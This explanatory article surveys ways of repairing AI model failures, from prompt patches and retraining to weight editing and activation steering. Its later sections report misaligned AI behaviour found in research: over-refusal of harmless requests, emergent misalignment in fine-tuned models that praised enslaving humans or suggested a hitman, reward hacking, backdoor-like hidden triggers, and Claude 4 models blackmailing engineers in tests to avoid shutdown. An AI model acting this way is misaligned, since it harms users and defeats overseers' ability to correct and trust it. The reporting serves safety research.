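The correction was right for the football players but wrong for many historical scenes, so, like the shutdown ban, it was too broad. But Raghavan calls the change "tuning", which could mean training, instructions or both, and mentions no prompt line. The case therefore shows how a model can apply a correction too widely, but provides little evidence about prompt lines in particular. Google's emergency response was an even broader override, which blocked correct images of people along with the wrong ones.

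On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that runs before Grok's replies had unexpectedly added a set of old, abandoned instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI therefore described a software error that altered the prompt, not retraining or a deliberate prompt patch.

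xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Matching a user's tone is harmless in most conversations. In a thread of extremist posts, the same instruction asks for more extremism, and in this case the model gave it more weight than its instructions to behave responsibly.

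The explanation covers only the accidental update. The Decoder reports that by 6 July xAI had also told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt but made a definite claim with the July prompt. The comparison is useful because the reporters changed the prompt and kept the question the same.

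A week after the incident, xAI patched its prompts again. Willison (2025) recorded that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found a meme about its own earlier posts. When they asked what it thought, it looked up Musk's opinions. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis, and another telling Grok not to trust or search outside sources on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. The company later added "even when asked" to the ban on searching.

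This line fixes Grok's answer to the surname question, but it could stop Grok from looking up news reports when a user asks how it behaved in July. That question is a benign neighbour, a harmless input that resembles the failing one. xAI could have avoided the problem by limiting the line to questions about Grok's name and opinions, though the model might then have failed on some other question about itself.

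### Whether newer models need fewer prohibitions

OpenAI patched the goblin habit by adding an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the prompt forbids mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are unmistakably relevant to the user's request. A programmer can therefore still get goblins in a fantasy game or pigeons in an app for pigeon racing. But the model has to judge what is relevant, so it could still leave out a creature that the user needs.

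Developers of newer models increasingly rely on that kind of judgement. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 percent for its most capable models (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said in that conversation that the old prompt had constrained these models too much, and that removing examples had helped because the models were more creative than the examples.

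In his summary of the conversation, Willison writes that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of results from the latest models. Shihipar said, more specifically, that a "do not do this" instruction has a very strong effect on Claude and can confuse the model if it conflicts with a later request from the user. His team therefore gives the model more background information and fewer hard constraints.

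Cat Wu described a related problem with instructions that are right only 90 percent of the time. The old prompt told the model always to verify changes to a user interface, which wastes time if the user only wants to replace some text. The team rewrote the line to explain why testing matters and to ask for it after larger changes. Wu questioned the new version too, because it doesn't define a large change and small changes may also need testing. Softening a rule makes it less likely to apply where it shouldn't, but the engineers then depend more on the model's judgement.

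Neither speaker gave figures for the effect on quality, although Shihipar said the new prompt had taken many evaluations to build. Wu said the team wasn't completely confident that a given change to the prompt improved the output. The figures in Willison's post come from OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6. In a sample of internal tests, leaner prompts raised coding scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent. That advice covers removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the figures don't measure the effect of prohibitions.

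Longer instructions can also help a great deal. In the study by Ni and colleagues, the larger model solved 27.67 percent of the held-out spreadsheet tasks without a skill, 48.33 percent with Anthropic's human-written skill, and 69.83 percent with the best merged skill. The human-written skill roughly halved the smaller model's score, from 19.00 to 9.67 percent. At Anthropic, by contrast, the older models are the ones that keep the full prompt. A line that helps one model may therefore hurt a stronger or weaker one, so engineers have to test it on each model that will use it.

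Removing a line from the prompt is also a patch, and the failure that the line prevented may return. Engineers can check for this if they kept the original failing case as a test. If they didn't, they may not know why the line is there, and leaving it in will seem safest.

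## Retraining on the failing cases

Retraining changes the system's weights, so engineers can't undo it by deleting an instruction, as they can with a prompt. It can fix failures that nobody could describe in a rule or a sentence, but the examples engineers choose also affect which other behaviours change.

The engineers first collect the failing cases and attach the correct answers. They then add similar cases, since a handful of failures rarely shows what the failures have in common. Finally, they mix in examples from the original training data and fine-tune the model on the mixture.

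For the plant controller, the engineers might start with the 24 needless shutdowns at high demand. Training on these alone can go wrong in two opposite ways. A large network might memorise the exact sensor readings in each case, and then shut down a healthy plant the next time the readings are slightly different. Or it might generalise too broadly and learn never to shut down at high demand, a policy that fits all 24 examples perfectly because each combines high demand with the answer "keep running". The engineers would then have trained the shutdown ban into the controller.

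Both controllers get all 24 training cases right, so the engineers need to add other cases. Varied versions of the failure make memorising less likely. Similar-looking cases that need the opposite answer, such as real faults at high demand, limit how broadly the model generalises from the failure.

### Forgetting and replay

Training on new examples can also destroy abilities that seem unrelated to them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the new training set doesn't include the old examples, training doesn't penalize errors on them, and the weights needed to handle them correctly can change a lot.

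The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing old training examples with the new ones. In the two-input classifier from the first section, a positive score means a shutdown. One training step on the healthy plant at high demand corrected the needless shutdown but broke the response to a real fault at high demand. Suppose the engineers now replay that fault as a training example and penalize a missed shutdown by how far the score falls below zero. They keep the step size at 0.7 and alternate between the two cases.

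| Training step | Vibration weight | Demand weight | Healthy plant, high demand | Real fault, high demand | Real fault, normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 (wrong) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1: healthy plant | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| 2: replayed fault | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 (wrong) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 3: healthy plant | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

After three steps the classifier gets all three cases right. The second step undoes the first step's change to the demand weight, but it also raises the weight on vibration, the only input that differs between the two high-demand cases. The third step leaves the vibration weight unchanged because vibration is zero in the healthy plant.

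Replay reliably protects only the kinds of case in the replayed sample. Real faults at high demand occur in 6 of 10,000 hours in the plant's records. A random sample of 1,000 hours has about a 53 percent chance of containing none of them, so the engineers should deliberately add rare cases where a mistake would be serious. They also have to check the old answers, because replaying needless shutdowns that were marked as correct will bring the original failure back.

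A company that fine-tunes another company's language model usually doesn't have the original training data, so it can't replay them. Even harmless training examples can then weaken the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a study in which benign fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in standard "dense" models.

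### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Replay doesn't help if the old data contain a shortcut of their own. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when training data contain two shortcuts and a repair targets only one.

UrbanCars is a set of pictures, each showing a car against a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, next to objects such as cows. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95 percent of pictures, and so does the object. The two matches are independent, so both occur in 90.25 percent of pictures and neither occurs in 0.25 percent.

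A network with ordinary training scored 97.6 percent on pictures with the same mix of cues. Li and colleagues then measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer, and compared several kinds of repair:

- General changes to training, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another.
- Edits that alter a suspected shortcut, for instance by swapping the background.
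- Methods that use a label for the shortcut in each picture to reweight or resample the data. Group DRO, for example, gives more weight to the groups of pictures with the most errors.
- Methods such as EIIL that guess those labels from the behaviour of a partly trained network.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to pictures with the usual mix of cues.

| Method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
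|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| EIIL, guesses after one training pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, guesses after two training passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

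Repairing the background shortcut with Group DRO more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and repairing the object shortcut doubled the loss from a misleading background. EIIL repaired a different shortcut depending on when it guessed the labels. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background. By the second pass, it relied about equally on the background and the object, and the guessed labels reflected the change.

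The last row shows Li and colleagues' proposed remedy. The network has one shared set of internal features but several final layers, each trained on pictures with one kind of edit, such as a swapped background. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. Accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell by only about one percentage point, to 96.7 percent. But developers have to know the types of shortcut in advance to make the edits.

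The same problem appeared with ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Many of its training photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered one standard network's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. An edit meant to reduce reliance on texture slightly increased reliance on the watermark, while the ensemble reduced it.

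Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple additive model. Each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it otherwise, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the car's shape has strength 3, the background 4 and the object 2:

| Picture | Both shortcuts in use | Object shortcut removed | Background shortcut removed |
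|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Misleading background | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Misleading object | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both misleading | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Removing the object shortcut causes new errors on pictures with a misleading background, because the object had helped the car's shape outweigh the background, but the worst total still rises from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut can make individual groups worse but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO showed the same pattern on UrbanCars, where repairing one shortcut increased the loss from the other but reduced the loss when both were misleading.

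The table also shows that the engineers need to remove only enough shortcuts for the genuine cue to outweigh those that remain, and that starting with the strongest takes the fewest repairs.

Alavi then tested the predictions on deep networks. One test used photos of birds in which the background and a watermark were both shortcuts. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered it from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2 percent. In a harder test with eight planted shortcuts, removing four cut accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading.

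These repairs trained the network on edited pictures that kept their original labels. If an edit accidentally changes the bird as well as the background, the label is wrong. When 5 percent of the edits had this fault and the repair covered only the background, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent, lower than before the repair. Engineers should therefore inspect a sample of repair examples before training, especially if another model produced them.

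Adding a training penalty to discourage reliance on shortcuts can suppress genuine cues along with the misleading ones, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers often retrain language models on failing cases to make them safer. They pair harmful requests with refusals and fine-tune the model on the pairs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* credits Bianchi and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that adding such pairs to fine-tuning data can make a model much safer without reducing its general ability. They also warned that too much safety training causes over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In the same year, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that look unsafe.

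More recent measurements show the same trade-off. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B blocked more than 90 percent of attacks after safety training, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20 percent. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning can block over 95 percent of unsafe prompts on standard tests, and gives an example of a small Llama model refusing a harmless XSTest prompt. These are small open models, so their refusal rates may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

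The number of harmless requests a model refuses depends as much on how many look harmful as on how often the model refuses those. Suppose 10,000 requests include 20 harmful ones and 300 harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses 90 percent of the harmful requests and 20 percent of the similar harmless ones refuses 18 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as with the shutdown ban.

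Over-refusal occurs even when every label in the safety data is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to the wording that surrounds the harmful part of a training example. Suppose one example asks how to build a bomb in a garage without the neighbours noticing, and the correct answer is a refusal. Training may link the refusal to the garage and the neighbours as well as the bomb. The model may then refuse to help someone build a surprise birthday present in a garage without the neighbours noticing. In the paper's experiments, the harmless requests a model refused were closer to this surrounding wording in the model's internal signals than the harmless requests it answered were.

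The birthday request is a benign neighbour, and engineers can add such requests to the training data with helpful answers. Both examples mention the garage and the neighbours, so those words no longer predict the answer, and the model has to learn to rely on the mention of the bomb. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two main lines of research on remedies. One changes training so that the model separates harmful and harmless prompts more sharply, for example by adding a stage before safety training. The other steers the model's activations while it runs, which can have side effects. The paper notes that neither line has done much to explain why correct labels still lead to wrong refusals.

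### How far a narrow change can spread

A model that over-refuses makes mistakes on prompts that resemble its training examples. Narrow training can also change a model's answers to questions with no obvious connection to its training examples.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each example paired a request for ordinary code with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary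 to its developers' intentions, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same training, the later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

The researchers taught the model to do something bad rather than repairing it, but the result matters for repairs because it shows how far the effects of a narrow set of examples can spread. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

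They used three controls to narrow down the cause:

- Secure code: the model trained on similar tasks with safe answers.
- Compliance: the model trained to stop refusing harmful requests.
- Requested flaws: the model trained on the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security.

None of these controls produced similar misalignment. The third is the most informative because it kept the code the same and changed only the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content alone. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 percent.

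The headline rate of 20 percent overstates how often a user would see such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers had chosen the eight questions because they drew interesting responses. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts and comparing each model with a version trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of two runs, so one run without the effect is weak evidence that a model is immune.

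### Why it spreads

The leading explanation is that a model has internal features that affect many kinds of behaviour. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on inputs unrelated to code. Suppressing such features during training can greatly reduce the misalignment.

This doesn't explain why training changes a general feature instead of teaching the model only to write bad code. According to one proposed answer, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the broad solution is more stable and gives a lower training error than the narrow one. A model that already represents harmful behaviour in general may need only a small change to use that representation, but a larger one to learn to be harmful only in Python.

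Betley and colleagues found the effect in a language model that had never been trained to act as an assistant, which ruled out the possibility that the effect depends on that training.

It is not yet clear which of the competing explanations is right, because researchers have tested them on different models and data (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). The same paper notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. A single bad persona would not easily explain that difference.

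### What reverses the effect and what hides it

Stopping training earlier may prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. For GPT-4o, which they couldn't save partway through training, a much lower learning rate (smaller training steps) removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance.

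Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment became detectable after about 40 steps, while the coding skill was still improving, so there was no clean point to stop. The two studies used different models and measures. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a copy as safe if a statistical test found no significant difference, but such a test can miss a small one. Under adversarial prompts, their early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) interprets their results as showing that early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed it in another.

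A developer who discovers the misalignment after training can fine-tune the model again on benign examples. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a fairly small number of these examples greatly reduces the misalignment, even when they come from a different narrow field. The repair looks nearly complete on ordinary test questions.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The misaligned answers almost disappeared. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned. That rate is still very low, but it is about ten times the rate without the prompt.

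Mixing the good and bad examples in one training run hid much more misalignment. When 20 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time with the Python prompt. In another mix, one recipe in five was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

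The training examples explain these results. Every harmful recipe contained fish and no harmless one did, so a model can fit the data by behaving badly only when fish come up. The harmless recipes teach it how to behave the rest of the time. But once a mention of fish triggers the bad behaviour, it is broad again and can affect answers unrelated to recipes.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. The model can then learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction, so its behaviour changes less when the instruction is absent. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on harmless data plus 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a question used the same format as those answers, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31 percent of responses. The researchers then repeated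 the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten models rarely or never made the claim without the instruction, but made it almost every time when the instruction was present. Some also made it when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Inoculation worked better when the model trained on its own responses or on examples that included reasoning, though some misalignment remained. The method is still useful if most users never produce the trigger, but developers can't assume they would guess the trigger themselves. If they still have the faulty training data, they should run the standard tests and also write test prompts that copy the data's format and subject matter.

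### Safety training that didn't reach agent tasks

In a November 2025 study described by Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. It trained models on coding environments from its own production training. The models learned to exploit loopholes in how tasks were scored, known as reward hacking, and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents.

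Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned several reward hacks through reinforcement learning alone and used some of them in new environments, but did not become generally misaligned.

In the Anthropic study, inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. It worked less well in most of the tests by Dubiński and colleagues, who think this is partly because Anthropic's models trained on their own responses and reasoned before answering. They also note that Anthropic tested its models without the training instruction, which was often the strongest trigger for misalignment in the Dubiński experiments.

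The gap between chat and agent tasks also affected a released product. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the models' safety training was chat without tools, while the tests required them to act through tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the requests.

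The researchers had first tried the obvious repair, training on cases like the failing test. They generated about 10,000 scenarios in which the assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but didn't. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they changed the examples so that the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

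A quite different set of examples did as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the assistant itself faced no temptation and had no tools. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

The advice examples also gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits, so the test became less useful for detecting the problem. Penalising the visible signs of a fault can hide the fault without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was trained on close copies of the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved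 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such copies.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the failing cases sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick that gets a model to break its rules, but they saw the blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure. Anthropic has since tested models in a broader range of simulated deployments and still found concerning behaviour, despite progress on the original blackmail tests.

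## Editing weights or steering activations

Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in a network, even if the engineers want to correct only one behaviour. Model editing changes only selected weights, and activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. People who use these methods hope that a smaller change will have smaller side effects.

It is reasonable to hope that a small edit will cause fewer regressions. A smaller training step changes the outputs for other inputs less, and a person can check and reverse three changed numbers more easily than three billion. But a single weight can affect every answer the network gives. The plant's two-input classifier computes 0.5 × vibration + 1 × demand and shuts the plant down when the score is above zero. The smallest edit that stops the needless shutdown at high demand lowers only the weight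 on demand, from 1 to just below zero, say −0.1.

After the edit, the healthy plant at high demand scores −0.2 and no longer shuts down, while both real faults still score above zero, so the edit passes every test the engineers have. But in a quiet hour, when demand is 1 below normal, the edit raises the score of a healthy plant without vibration from −1 to 0.1, which causes a needless shutdown.

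### Rewriting one fact

Much early work on model editing dealt with facts in language models. Suppose the plant's turbine supplier moves from Hamburg to Lyon, and the operators' assistant keeps giving the old city. ROME, a method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects such an answer in two stages. It first locates where the model looks up the fact. To do this, it adds noise to the supplier's name until the model stops giving the answer, then restores internal signals one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

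ROME then edits one weight matrix, W, in a layer found this way. The matrix turns a pattern of signals k, which represents the supplier, into an output that carries facts about it. The editor works out which output v would make the model answer "Lyon", and changes W so that k produces v. In its simplest form, the edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀ / (k · k)

The output for any other pattern j then changes by the correction, v − Wk, multiplied by (k · j) / (k · k). If k is (1, 2), the output for (2, 1) changes by four fifths of the correction and the output for (2, −1) doesn't change. The same overlap effect occurs in fine-tuning, but here it is confined to one matrix. ROME also uses statistics from ordinary text to find an edit that disturbs common patterns less. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

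*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes how researchers test such edits. The two main datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, are used to test whether the edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and answers questions about unrelated facts as before. CounterFact uses false statements as its edits because a model might already have learned true ones in training.

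These checks don't cover the consequences of changing a fact. If the supplier is now in Lyon, it is also in France, and the model should stop calling it a German company. If the edit is too narrow, the assistant can give the right city and the wrong country. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023 to test whether an edit carries through to related facts and whether the model forgets things it knew before the edit.

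An edit can also pass the usual tests without teaching the model the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated versions of both the edits and the test questions. After an edit saying that the supplier is based in Lyon, a model that had learned the fact should rarely complete "The supplier is not based in" with "Lyon". The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of locate-and-edit methods comes from shortcuts, such as tying the supplier's name to the word "Lyon" regardless of what the sentence says.

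### Many edits in a row

Early editing methods worked badly when engineers used them to make thousands of fixes. *HiEdit* (2026) describes ROME and MEMIT as designed for isolated edits and prone to conflicts and forgetting when edits are made in sequence. In its tests, models edited with most methods scored much lower on general language tasks after 5,000 edits. Edits that insert longer free text instead of single facts do damage sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), models edited this way with two earlier methods, AnyEdit and RECT, fell to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after only 100 edits.

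*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) links the damage to drift in the weights. Each edit adds a correction to the same few matrices, and the corrections accumulate. The paper tracked the overall size of the edited weights and found that general language ability declined as the weights drifted. Some editors limit the drift with a penalty based on earlier edits, but they could still deteriorate after thousands of edits. Editors whose results are equivalent to making all the edits in one batch stayed stable after 10,000 edits.

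Several recent methods can make many more edits than the early ones before performance degrades. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, the model's accuracy on the three tasks was still within 1 to 2 percent of the original's, and HiEdit still performed well after 20,000 edits. Both results come from the papers that introduced the methods, so they may be somewhat optimistic. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three methods that share a normalisation step were largely stable up to 30,000 edits, while the others degraded rapidly. This progress may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that performance generally worsened as the number of edits rose from 1 to 200, although 50 edits often did little more harm than one.

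Scores on general tasks can also stay stable when an edit causes regressions on closely related facts. The tasks in these studies include judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. A model can do both as well as before while giving the wrong city for every company that resembles the turbine supplier.

### Repairs with a proof

Some repair methods guarantee their result for the inputs that engineers list. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), engineers specify a set of inputs and the outputs the network must give on them. The algorithm then finds the smallest change to one layer that satisfies every requirement, or proves that no change to that layer can.

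The plant's classifier is simple enough to do this by hand. If d is the weight on demand, the healthy plant scores 2 × d at high demand and −1 × d in the quiet hour. Both scores must be below zero, but no value of d makes them so, which means that adjusting the existing weights can't work. The engineers can repair the classifier if they let it add a constant to the score. With a constant of −0.3 and a demand weight of 0.1, it classifies both healthy cases and both real faults correctly.

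Deep networks are harder because most of their units pass on a signal only when it is positive. Changing a weight alters the size of the signals and which units switch on, so the output can jump. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by making two copies of the network. They leave one unchanged to determine which units are on, and edit the weights of the other, which computes the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so a standard solver can find the smallest change quickly.

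The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear picture of a digit and the same picture in fog. In a network made of such on-off units, the line splits into segments on which the output changes linearly. If the answer is right at both ends of a segment, it is right everywhere in between, so the algorithm needs to check only the ends.

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and regressions can still occur on others because the smallest change in the weights isn't necessarily the smallest change in behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured these regressions by repairing an image classifier on 752 photographs, most of which it had misclassified. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs, originally 93.6 percent, fell by 5.3 points when they repaired the best of the layers they tried, and by much more when they repaired some of the earlier layers.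 Fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs lowered it by 13.4 to 15.4 points.

Fine-tuning did better on the foggy digits when its settings were right:

| Repair on 100 lines | Accuracy lost on clear digits (points) | Accuracy gained on new foggy digits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Provable repair, third layer | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, first setting | 31.4 | 37.7 |
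| Fine-tuning, second setting | 3.2 | 60.0 |

With the second setting, fine-tuning lost only slightly more than the best provable repair and helped far more with foggy digits that neither method had seen. Provable repair has no such settings to get wrong, and its guarantee covers every point on each line, whereas fine-tuning guarantees nothing about points between its training examples.

The third test used a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision and sometimes broke a safety rule. The network has five inputs, but the algorithm could handle regions of at most two dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices of the input space. The repair made all ten slices provably safe. Outside them, it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations and made none of 5,466 correct advisories wrong, while fine-tuning made 650 wrong. The proof does not rule out the remaining 290 violations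 because it covers only the ten slices, and an aircraft can easily be in a situation outside them.

The repaired network also has an unusual structure, because it keeps both copies. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that leaves the structure unchanged. For language models, earlier provable methods could edit only the final classification layer, which often has two to five outputs and so offers little room for a repair. *WARP* (2026) extended the guarantee to inner layers. Like the earlier guarantees, it covers the repair samples, so engineers still have to choose those samples well.

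### What 16 repair methods fixed and broke

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the hope about small changes a larger test, running 16 repair methods on five image classifiers, from a small digit reader to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two work on layers, and eight look for the neurons responsible for the failure and change only those.

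Of the 80 combinations of method and classifier, 17 failed outright because the method either didn't run or cut accuracy by more than 10 percent. Only 11 of the other 63 fixed more than 5 percent of the classifier's faults without lowering its accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used whole-model methods.

| Level of the repair | Average share of faults fixed | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 5.99% | 0.94% |
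| Neuron | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% |

Methods that changed only selected neurons broke almost as many cases as whole-model methods but fixed half as many faults. One of them, I-REPAIR, had an average negative flip rate of 4.05 percent. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes the entire network on altered images, had a rate of 0.48 percent, though it also fixed fewer faults. How strongly a method changed the network seems to have mattered more than how many weights it could change. The most cautious method, GenMuNN, caused no regressions on four of the five classifiers, but it fixed nothing on them either.

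Accuracy can hide much of this. A method called Editable Training fixed 36.49 percent of one classifier's faults and broke 12.39 percent of inputs, but the net gain was much smaller than the difference between those percentages because they are shares of different totals. The figures fit a classifier of colour and greyscale pictures that got 65.54 percent of 10,000 test images right and so had 3,446 faults. The first percentage must be a share of those faults, because the classifier got fewer than 36.49 percent of all the images wrong. The second is a share of all 10,000 images.

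- Fixed: 36.49 percent of 3,446, or about 1,257 images.
- Broken: 12.39 percent of 10,000, or 1,239 images.

The net gain is about 18 images, or 0.18 percentage points. The repair changed the results for about 2,500 images, and the classifier now misclassifies nearly one in five of the images it used to get right. Accuracy alone doesn't show this because the gains and losses almost cancel out.

The methods also worked better on small networks. Apricot adjusts the weights using 20 helper models trained on parts of the data. It fixed over 70 percent of the small digit classifier's faults, with a negative flip rate of 0.39 percent, but it cut the largest classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent.

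### Steering the signals

Activation steering avoids permanent changes. The engineers run a language model on pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour, such as a frank answer and a flattering one, and record its internal signals at a chosen layer. The average difference between the two sets of signals gives a direction, v. While the model runs, they add a multiple of it:

new signal = old signal + α × v

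A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, unlike retraining. But the layer's signals carry everything the model is processing, so adding to them can change other behaviours too.

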